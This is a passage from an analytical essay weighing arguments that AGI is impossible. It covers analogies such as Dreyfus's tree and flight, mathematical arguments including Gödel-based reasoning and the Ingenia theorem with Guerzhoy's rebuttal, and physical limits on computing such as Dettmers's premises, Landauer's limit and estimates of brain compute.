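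Hostile AI did not clearly share the first feature even in 2015, because nobody knew how much warning there would be. Forecasters have since mostly underestimated AI progress, which makes centuries of warning hard to count on. The second feature was a better reason to dismiss it. Ng said he didn't know how to work productively on something so far away, and one participant in the discussion thought this described the situation fairly, even for someone who had looked into it. That objection has weakened because researchers now have capable AI systems to experiment on.

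The same discussion includes a good example of testing an analogy. One participant compared AI to fire, arguing that early people kept using fire without first proving it safe, although some of them got burnt. Another replied that fire doesn't improve its own functioning. This difference matters because people could learn to handle fire while it stayed the same. Whether AI will improve itself in the relevant way is a separate question, but the reply clarified what the two sides disagreed about.

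### Dreyfus's tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared progress in AI with climbing a tree to reach the Moon. The climber gets closer with every branch, but the tallest known tree is about 116 metres high and the Moon is more than three million times as far away, so the climber will have to stop and find another method.

The comparison is therefore about the route, not whether anyone can reach the Moon. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, divided intelligent activity into four types and argued that only two could be programmed. The other two depended on human ways of processing information, such as tolerating ambiguity, and significant progress on them "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. He accepted that people could in principle build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like those of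 a human being.

Dreyfus's comparison of AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon works only if digital computers, like trees, have a limit, and that limit is below human ability. He gave reasons to expect such a limit but didn't calculate one. Digital computers now hold conversations full of ambiguity, so any limit is higher than he thought. But the programs that do this learn from enormous numbers of examples, and programmers never wrote most of the rules these programs follow. Dreyfus was therefore much more accurate about the programs of 1965 than about the computers that ran them.

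### Comparisons with a known record

A comparison can also be evidence without a known mechanism if both cases belong to a class with a known success rate. The Paris Academy received about 300 papers on squaring the circle, all of them wrong. From that record, the rule of succession (a standard formula for estimating a chance from past results) gives the next paper a (0 + 1)/(300 + 2), or 1 in 302, chance of being right.

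A forecaster can learn much more from this kind of record about the next proposal than about the whole technology. The same formula gives an even chance that at least one of the next 300 papers will succeed. That figure is far too high for squaring the circle, because a proof rules out every paper. It would have been a sensible warning for flying machines, since no such proof existed against them. Hundreds of failed designs justified betting against any particular inventor, but they were weak evidence that nobody would ever fly.

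The choice of class also matters. In 1903 a forecaster could have classed the aeroplane with problems that people had failed to solve since antiquity, or with machines that already worked as unmanned models. The second class is much more informative, because a working model shows that the principle works.

### Showing that an argument proves too much

Analogies are strongest against a bad argument. *Logical Analogies* (Govier, 1985) describes how a critic can refute an argument by building another with the same structure that is plainly wrong. The writer Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin because nearly all heroin addicts had started with marijuana. The philosopher Herbert Heidelberger replied that nearly all of them had started by drinking water.

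Flight can be used in the same way. If someone argues that a machine is impossible because every attempt to build it has failed, a fair answer is that the same argument would have ruled out the aeroplane in 1902. Critics of a mathematical proof that AGI is out of reach have used a similar parallel with image recognition. But a parallel of this kind refutes only the argument, so marijuana might still lead to heroin for some other reason, and the machine might still be impossible.

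### In defence of the sceptics

The best defence of a sceptic who uses an analogy is that people can often recognise a hopeless case before they can explain why it is hopeless. A patent examiner who has seen fifty overbalanced wheels is right to reject the fifty-first before finding the mistake in it. The philosopher Stephen Barker, whose view Govier discusses, pointed out that the general rule behind an analogy is nearly always more doubtful than the conclusion about the particular case. If so, requiring sceptics to state the rule first would mean rejecting good judgements.

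This defence is strongest when the sceptic has seen many similar cases and learned how they turned out. The patent examiner has, but Newcomb had no comparable experience of aeroplanes.

A sceptic may also use an analogy only to decide what deserves attention. Bartha notes that many analogies are meant to show that an idea is worth investigating, without giving it any particular probability. A negative analogy can similarly be a reason to give a proposal low priority. This is reasonable when time is limited, as long as nobody later reports the decision as a finding that the technology is impossible.

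Finally, the analogy may be only the memorable part of a longer argument. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus criticised someone who had recommended ending British funding for AI research mainly because earlier optimistic predictions had failed. Dreyfus thought this argument was too weak, because better programs might soon overcome the difficulty. He said his own book had identified a pattern in the failures and explained why they happened where they did. To refute him, a critic has to answer that explanation rather than mock his tree analogy.

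### Flight and fission as arguments for AGI

People who expect AGI often point out that experts were wrong about flight. As a reason to expect AGI, this comparison fails the same test as Newcomb's circle analogy, because it leaves out what the two technologies have in common. A proper comparison would have to identify a gap in a particular argument against AGI like the one in Newcomb's argument against flight, or show that there is evidence for AGI like the evidence from birds and Chanute's estimate of how light an engine had to be. The human brain is the obvious candidate for a counterpart to birds, but there is no agreed counterpart to Chanute's estimate, a measurable quantity that would be enough for AGI once engineers reached it.

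The analogy with flight is a fair reply to the claim that a machine can't be intelligent unless it works like a brain, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

The comparison with nuclear fission usually supports a narrower claim. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen uses the story to show that a sudden advance can surprise even senior experts and leave institutions unprepared. One example is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. Leahy was also a poor guide to what physicists expected. He knew about chemical explosives, and a reactor had been running for more than two years by the time Truman became president.

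Fission is weaker evidence when people use it to argue that AGI will come soon. Szilard thought of the chain reaction within weeks of Rutherford's "moonshine" speech, but this supports an early date for AGI only if AGI also lacks just one discovery and somebody is about to make it. A forecaster could compare AGI to controlled fusion with at least as much justification, and would then expect a long wait.

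## Mathematical arguments that AGI cannot be built

A mathematical proof would be a much better reason to dismiss AGI than an analogy, because no discovery in physics or engineering can overturn a theorem. For example, mathematics rules out a program that shortens every file and can restore them all. Philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists have tried to rule out AGI with similar arguments. But a theorem applies only to things with exact definitions, and nobody has an exact definition of human intelligence. Each argument therefore needs further premises to connect the mathematics with real people and machines, and these premises are usually the weak part.

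### Five kinds of argument

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Michael Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts doubts about language models by what they imply about human-level language. The last column of the table adds what each kind of argument would rule out if correct.

| Category | Claim about human-level language | An example Guerzhoy discusses | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
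| Uncomputable | No computer program can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem | Every digital computer |
| Intractable | A program could produce it, but would take impossibly long | Jerry Fodor's worry about how a mind finds the beliefs that matter to a new problem | Every digital computer, in practice |
| Unlearnable | A fast enough program exists, but a language model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world | One way of making the program |
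| Beyond capacity | No language model could contain such a program, however people trained it | The description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that stitch word sequences together | Language models |
| Category error | Producing it isn't computation at all | Part of Noam Chomsky's 2023 case against ChatGPT | Anything that only computes |

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments are about learnability, even when they sound stronger. A big enough neural network can represent almost any mechanism, so someone who says that language models have no model of the world is doubting that training on text will produce one. Limits on capacity do exist, but they apply to simpler systems. For example, a program that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words can't add arbitrarily long numbers.

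This finding matters to a forecaster because what a machine can learn depends on its data and training method, and engineers can change both. Guerzhoy also separates claims that something is uncomputable or intractable, which require a proof, from claims that it "may be", which are only conjectures. He found that even the arguments he could state exactly were far from proved. Usually, either cognitive scientists don't know enough about thinking to supply the premises, or the mathematics covers only the hardest cases of a problem and not the typical ones.

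### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any formal system F that can handle basic arithmetic, he showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. F would then be inconsistent, meaning that it proves both a statement and its negation. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true.

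The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. Suppose a machine can prove exactly the statements a human mathematician can. Its proofs are then the proofs of some formal system F, so it can't prove G. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. She can therefore do something the machine can't, and the same argument works against any other machine.

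The standard reply is that the mathematician hasn't seen that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to describe all of her mathematical ability, so it would be enormously complicated, and she has no obvious way to check its consistency.

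No one knows that people are consistent, either. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were plain logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that the axioms led to a contradiction. If human mathematicians are sometimes inconsistent, a machine that matches them can be too, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit what an inconsistent machine can prove.

*Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound calculation procedure". They could still use a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound, or one that is only usually right. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave another reply to Lucas, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but his inability to do so does not show a serious gap in his intelligence.

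According to *Paradigms for computation*, many intelligent people reasoned from Gödel's work that if nobody can automate mathematics completely, computers can't do mathematics, and human creativity must be beyond them. AI systems have now solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, so that conclusion was wrong. Penrose's narrower argument is about what a machine could ever prove, and these successes don't refute it. But it has little bearing on AGI as most people define it, because hardly any intellectual work consists of recognising the truth of one's own Gödel sentence.

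### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) concludes that copying the mind might take far too long, even if the mind is a kind of computation. The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to produce human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent.

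Each item of data pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, only a smaller set B_s is human-like in that situation. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, such that

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here |B_s|/|B| is the score that random guessing would get, and ε(n) is the advantage over guessing that Ingenia needs. The advantage can be tiny, as long as it doesn't eventually shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. Suppose there are two possible behaviours in each situation and only one is human-like. If n is 100 and the required advantage is 1/n², the program has to be right only 50.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia's method can also fail to find such a program on some attempts, provided its chance of success meets the same condition as the advantage.

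Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in polynomial time. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Doubling n multiplies n³ by 8 but squares an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one task would solve another task that mathematicians already have reason to think is hard. The hard task here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program that short does noticeably better than random guessing. They are promised that one of the two is true.

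Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* proves that learning programs in this way is NP-hard, which answered a long-standing question. Roughly, a fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could feed it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat this many times, and look at the best program. If a perfect short program exists, her method should eventually find one that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, it can't find one. She would therefore have a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her method can't exist.

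"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that matching people in situations of realistic complexity would take astronomical resources, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" at best. It argues that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole, which the paper claims is impossible.

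The theorem is about the difficulty of finding the program, not of running it. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that human thinking may be fast, and they accept that AGI is possible in principle. If they are right, p can still be 1, but the chance that machine learning produces AGI by any date worth planning for is close to zero.

### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, but in the proof she gives it strings that nobody has shown to resemble human behaviour. A method could work well on human behaviour and still fail on those strings. This is the main objection in Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (preprint 2024, journal version 2026).

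The reduction does work if AI-by-Learning means learning from any source of data that a computer can sample quickly. But then the theorem shows only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which computer scientists have known for decades. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) credits Leslie Valiant with pointing out in 1984 that such results follow directly from the assumptions behind cryptography. Anyone with the key can compute a good cipher quickly, but nobody can quickly learn to imitate it from examples of its output.

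Human behaviour is much more orderly than that. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, reflects the rules of chess. Guerzhoy compares the proof to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because its general type is NP-hard, without checking whether that puzzle is easy.

He also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that machines can already do. The mathematics would be the same if someone replaced "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a mid-grey, which is trivially easy.

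Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since Ingenia, their imagined engineer, has better data and an easier target than any real engineer. Such a bound, like Purcell's calculation about starships, holds only if every simplification makes the task easier. Their proof lets the data come from an arbitrary source, which makes the task harder, so the result isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of learning from people.

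One possible defence is that the proof restricts the data to sources a computer can sample in polynomial time. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers this restriction significant. Guerzhoy answers that it still allows strings that no human would ever produce.

A better defence starts from another remark in the 2024 paper, that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. Records of human behaviour might then include the results of arbitrary algorithms, some of them impossible to learn. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the steps people took, and that the task may become unreasonable if they don't. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that someone else encrypts with a secret random key, so failing at this doesn't show that a machine lacks a human ability.

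The theorem also fits badly with what language models already do. Its standard for success is only slightly better than chance, and a model trained on human writing predicts the next word far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues say that impressive AI systems turn out not to be human-like when tested rigorously. That may often be true, but a system can fail such tests and still beat chance by a wide margin. They could reply that this advantage will disappear as situations become more complex, because the theorem is about how difficulty grows. But the theorem doesn't specify the level of complexity at which this should begin.

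Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as an argument about AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI is learnable, and he doesn't claim that it does. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is as hard to learn as the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. They would also have to allow for learning methods that suit the structure of human behaviour, as some neural networks suit the structure of photographs.

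Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that imitating people doesn't explain how they think. In an article from Radboud University, they compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone understood the tides. This is a fair warning to psychologists but not an objection to AGI, because a machine could do people's work without explaining their minds, just as a tide table helps sailors without explaining the tides.

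### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they say no mathematical model can predict such systems well enough. Rapaport (2023) sets out this reasoning and replies to it in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*

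Complex systems, as they use the term, have several features that the usual methods can't handle. What happens next depends on more than the last step or two, and averaging over time and space loses information. They argue that an approximate model doesn't help, because its errors grow exponentially.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, replies that they prove much less than they claim. They say they mean impossibility in the strict mathematical sense, and give the halting problem as an example. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they offer no comparable proof about complex systems, only the evidence that such systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model". Newcomb similarly limited his argument against aeroplanes to known materials and forces.

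They expect no new mathematics to help. They say it would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled out such an advance. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

He also rejects the premise that an AGI has to emulate a brain. Emulation copies in detail how a system works, while a simulation, as he uses the word, only has to give the same results. There is also no standard human brain to copy, and an AGI only needs to fall somewhere within the range of human ability. His other main objection is that an AGI doesn't need to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, so the sensible test is whether the cars have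 fewer serious accidents than people do.

Weather forecasting shows what is right and wrong in their argument. If a small error in a forecast doubles every day, it is 64 times as large after six days, so nobody can say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. But a computer model can still produce realistic storms and fronts long after it has stopped matching the real weather. Similarly, a machine can say something sensible without predicting what any actual person would have said. It can also correct itself with new observations, as a forecaster does each morning.

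Landgrebe and Smith also apply their argument to language, writing that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Language models trained on huge amounts of text now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They still make mistakes, so Landgrebe and Smith could say that the models don't respond appropriately in "any given conversation", but people don't meet that standard either.

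### How much depends on unproved assumptions

The Ingenia theorem would still be conditional even if its data represented human behaviour. A participant in the online discussion *AI Tools in Society* quotes the exact version from the paper's appendix, that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would imply NP ⊆ BPP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. BPP is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time using random choices, with occasional errors allowed. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems lie outside BPP, but nobody has proved it.

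The better-known question of whether P equals NP is similar but leaves out the random choices. It was still open in June 2026, when *Respect the P v NP Problem* appeared. The article points out that advances in AI and other computing have already brought many of the practical benefits expected if P equalled NP. Computers can do well on the problems people care about without a fast method for the worst cases.

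In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions with up to three variables each. It held that any method for solving every case needs a number of steps that grows exponentially, like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), describes the refutation and the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic (2026) posted a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, after one of its internal models found the core algorithm with no human input. Results that relied on the hypothesis no longer have that support.

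The refutation doesn't by itself affect the Ingenia theorem, which assumes instead that NP is not contained in BPP. A method can be faster than exponential and still slower than polynomial. For example, a method that takes 2 to the power of √n steps is far faster than one that takes 2ⁿ when n is large, but its step count eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. At n = 10,000, it takes about 10³⁰ steps. P versus NP also remains open, because the hypothesis was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

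A forecaster might reasonably become a little less sure of other unproved assumptions after a widely used one fails, but this should make almost no difference to her view of AGI. Suppose she was 95 per cent sure that NP is not contained in BPP, but thought there was only a 5 per cent chance that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the strings in the proof. If the two premises are independent, the chance that both hold is about 4.8 per cent, and it falls to 4 per cent if she cuts the 95 to 80. As with Kaku's argument against invisibility, most of the doubt is about whether the mathematics applies to the case in dispute.

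Results of this kind also describe how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, not how much any particular machine would need. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that people who use them to predict that AI will be weak ignore extra computing resources and the large practical returns of a small advantage in intelligence. An AGI doesn't have to solve every case of a hard problem. As Rapaport notes, people can solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, although the general problem is NP-hard.

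### If a physical process produced human minds

Guerzhoy also has an argument for people who think the mind is entirely physical. On that view, physical processes on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, and we notice only because we couldn't have existed otherwise. Guerzhoy thinks doubting the unproved assumption that P differs from NP would be more reasonable than believing in so unlikely an event.

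A critic's easiest reply is to drop the claim of intractability, but the argument from evolution is weaker than it looks even against someone who keeps it. Intractability is about how fast the required resources grow as a problem gets larger, which can't be inferred from a single success at one size. Evolution also had a whole planet and about four billion years, so a process that was feasible for the Earth could still need more resources than a company has. And Ingenia must learn from samples of human behaviour, which evolution didn't do. Evolution's success is good evidence that some physical route to human intelligence exists, but not that machine learning is one.

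A dualist, who believes that the mind is not physical, would reject Guerzhoy's starting point. On this view, evolution may have produced human bodies, but that doesn't explain where minds came from, so it can't show that minds are easy to make. But some dualists think physical causes in the brain account for everything people say and do. They can agree that a machine might do all the intellectual work humans do, and deny only that it would have a mind. To argue that AGI is impossible, a dualist has to say that something non-physical changes what people can do, in a way no physical machine could match. That is a claim about the brain, and neuroscientists could in principle find evidence for or against it.

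Others accept that the mind is physical but deny that it works by computation. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the computational theory of mind, describes philosophical arguments of this sort as attempts to show that the nature of intelligence makes AGI fundamentally impossible. Penrose takes a more limited position, suggesting that human thought may be computation in some sense, but not a kind that an ordinary computer can carry out. Someone who agrees with him can reply to Guerzhoy that nature produced minds by a process to which the mathematics of ordinary computers doesn't apply.

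That answer would save the claim that digital computers can't think as people do, but only by assuming physics that nobody has yet found in the brain. It would not make AGI physically impossible, because engineers could try to build machines that use whatever unusual physical process brains rely on. AGI would be missing a mechanism, as nuclear energy was in 1933.

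## Physical limits on computing and what the human brain shows

Computers are physical machines, so physics limits what they can do, whatever program they run. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that these limits are close enough to rule out AGI. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI and specialises in making AI models run efficiently, so he is writing about his own field. He still thinks AI is useful, and a month later, in *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, Dettmers (2026) urged people to learn to work with AI agents. But only a law of nature could make AGI physically impossible, and most of his premises are trends or definitions.

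### Dettmers's five premises

| Premise | Kind of claim | What it would show if true |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data costs more the further it has to go | Consequence of physical law | Every computer pays this cost, and so does the brain |
| Linear progress needs exponential resources | Trend | Each step costs more than the last |
| Chips stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018 | Trend | More computing requires more spending |
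| Scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left | Forecast based on trends | Bigger models stop being much better by about the end of 2027 |
| True AGI must do physical work | Definition | An AI that does only intellectual work doesn't count |

The premise about moving data is sound. A chip has to charge a wire to send a bit along it, and a longer wire takes more charge. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give typical costs for modern chips. One arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5,000. Fetching a whole 16-bit number therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as using it once. (Dettmers says that the cost of movement grows as the square of the distance. In the standard formula the energy grows only in proportion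 to the wire's length, though the delay along a plain wire does grow as its square.)

Memory has fallen behind processing power. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), processing power has been growing threefold every two years, memory speed 1.6-fold, and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates multiply processing power by 243, memory speed by about 10, and connection speed by about 5.

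But a law that makes computing resource-intensive doesn't set a limit on intelligence, let alone one below human level. To establish such a limit, Dettmers would need to calculate it, as Purcell did for rockets. He says the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is "close to physically optimal", but he doesn't derive a limit that applies to every other design. A commenter under Dettmers's essay pointed out that it leaves out analog hardware such as memristors, which store a value as an electrical resistance and can calculate with it where it is stored, which avoids much of the data movement.

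Dettmers generalises from many fields that linear progress needs exponential resources. He reasons that most new ideas in a mature field add little because they refine earlier ones, and that experiments get more expensive, as they have in particle physics. Suppose he is right and each equal step towards AGI costs ten times as much as the one before. If AGI is two steps away, the last step will cost 100 times as much as the latest one did. If it is ten steps away, the last step will cost 10 billion times as much, and nobody will ever pay for it. Dettmers doesn't estimate how many steps remain. Ten steps would keep F(T), the chance that AGI arrives by year T, close to zero for good, but would not change p, the chance that AGI is possible at all.

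He chooses to define AGI as including physical work, and many forecasters define it differently. His reasons are mostly economic. Factories already use specialised robots, data for training general ones is expensive to collect, and he would rather spend two minutes unloading his dishwasher than buy a machine to do it. None of these reasons suggests that it is physically impossible for a robot to do what human bodies do every day.

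### Fu's reply about idle chips

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, replied within a week that existing chips spend most of their time idle. According to his figures, summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often used only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and running a finished model often used less than 10 per cent. Fu also called models a lagging indicator, because those available in December 2025 were trained on older hardware, and the results of training on clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips were not yet known.

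The low utilisation is partly a symptom of the problem Dettmers describes, since a chip can't calculate while it waits for data. Dettmers and Fu mainly disagree about how much of that waiting better software could remove. In their debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers based his argument on the difficulty of moving data, and Fu based his on the performance that programmers were leaving unused.

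Raising utilisation from 20 per cent to 100 would multiply useful computing by five, and could happen only once. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020. At that rate, using all the unused capacity Fu identifies in training would provide about one more year of growth. This is a good argument against a prediction that growth will stop within months, but not against one that it will stop in ten years.

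### Chips and scaling in 2026

Dettmers wrote that graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". Sales data contradict this. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on NVIDIA's GB300 bought 3.6 times as much performance as a dollar spent on its A100, released in 2020. Epoch has no figure for 2018, but the comparison doesn't need one because both chips came out after the supposed peak.

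Epoch's measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip gets no credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. This weakens one reply Dettmers might make, that the later gains came from one-off tricks such as calculating with shorter numbers. A better reply is that Epoch uses peak ratings, which include arithmetic the chip may be unable to do in practice because memory supplies the data too slowly.

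Timed training runs meet that objection, and the chips released since his essay did well on them. In November 2026 NVIDIA (2026) published results from MLPerf, a benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. The test based on the language model DeepSeek-V3 took 4.14 minutes on 1,024 of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin chips, compared with 8.03 minutes on the same number of GB300s. Across seven tests, performance per chip was 1.4 to 2 times as high. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that Vera Rubin does more than ten times as much work per watt as the previous generation when running agents.

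These comparisons come from the manufacturer and leave out price. Vera Rubin would have to cost 1.4 to 2 times as much as its predecessor to cancel the gain in training per dollar. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reports that the price increase will take effect in early 2027 and is caused by the price of memory, which Dettmers expected to become relatively more expensive.

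His forecast about scaling runs until December 2027. Over most of its first year, scaling showed no sign of reaching a limit. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, which date from 2022, and Meta expects to have one with more than twice that capacity by January 2028.

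Dettmers is right that this can't go on indefinitely. Epoch estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about 525 billion in five years and 276 trillion in ten, more than twice the world's annual output. Money could run short sooner. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, which fits his warning that hardware could turn from an asset into a liability. But a surplus of chips means only that demand has fallen short of supply, and it makes computing cheaper for anyone who still wants it.

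### Landauer's limit

Dettmers also writes that digital computation is close to its physical limits. For energy, physicists can calculate such a limit. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to a known value whatever it held before. The cell could have been in either of two states and is now in one, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, so the erasure releases heat of at least

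E = kT ln 2,

where T is the absolute temperature. This is Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who published it in 1961. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin it comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) derives a limit on arithmetic from this. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least 8 bits, plus a few more in the intermediate steps. If each operation erases ten bits, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 managed about 10¹³, roughly three million times fewer.

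Much of that gap is overhead. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, though some of those transistors do other things. A bare circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers might need about 4,800.

Present technology will reach its limit much earlier. Ho and colleagues assume that a transistor needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to store a bit reliably, and that even a chip with very little overhead must switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. That gives a central estimate of 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule for the switching alone. Including the energy lost in wires and leaking currents lowers the estimate to 4.7 × 10¹⁵, still about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. The energy needed to move data, Dettmers's soundest premise, therefore lowers the limit for this kind of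 chip but leaves considerable room for improvement.

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) reports the rate of progress. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years and a three-million-fold improvement about 44.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An ordinary AND gate loses some whenever it outputs a 0, since three different pairs of inputs give that result. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that the only way around the limit is to compute reversibly, with circuits whose inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs. Nobody has built a large, useful reversible computer.

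The calculation disproves the claim that the laws of physics are about to stop computers from becoming more efficient, but it does not show that engineers can get anywhere near the limit. Purcell's perfect antimatter engine also obeys every physical law, and nobody expects to build one. Landauer's ceiling is more than 6,000 times higher than Ho and colleagues', and getting from one to the other would take a kind of device that isn't in production. The limit also covers only energy, while memory, bandwidth or cost can constrain a real computer. And a figure for operations per joule can't help determine whether AGI is possible without an estimate of how many operations AGI needs.

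### How much computing matches a brain

The human brain shows that a physical object can do the range of intellectual work humans do, as birds showed that flight was possible. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts the brain's power consumption at about 20 watts, roughly that of a dim light bulb. Unless the mind depends on something that isn't physical, no law of nature can forbid general intelligence in a machine of that size and power.

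In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a survey for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. The method he trusts most is to count the signals passing through synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and imitating the effect of a signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second.

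Another of Carlsmith's methods uses Landauer's limit to cap the brain's computation. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can erase at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation that matters erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many of these operations per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it isn't clear that the brain's activity can be divided into operations that each erase a bit. He also scaled up from artificial systems that perform the tasks of the retina or the visual cortex, but gave those results less weight.

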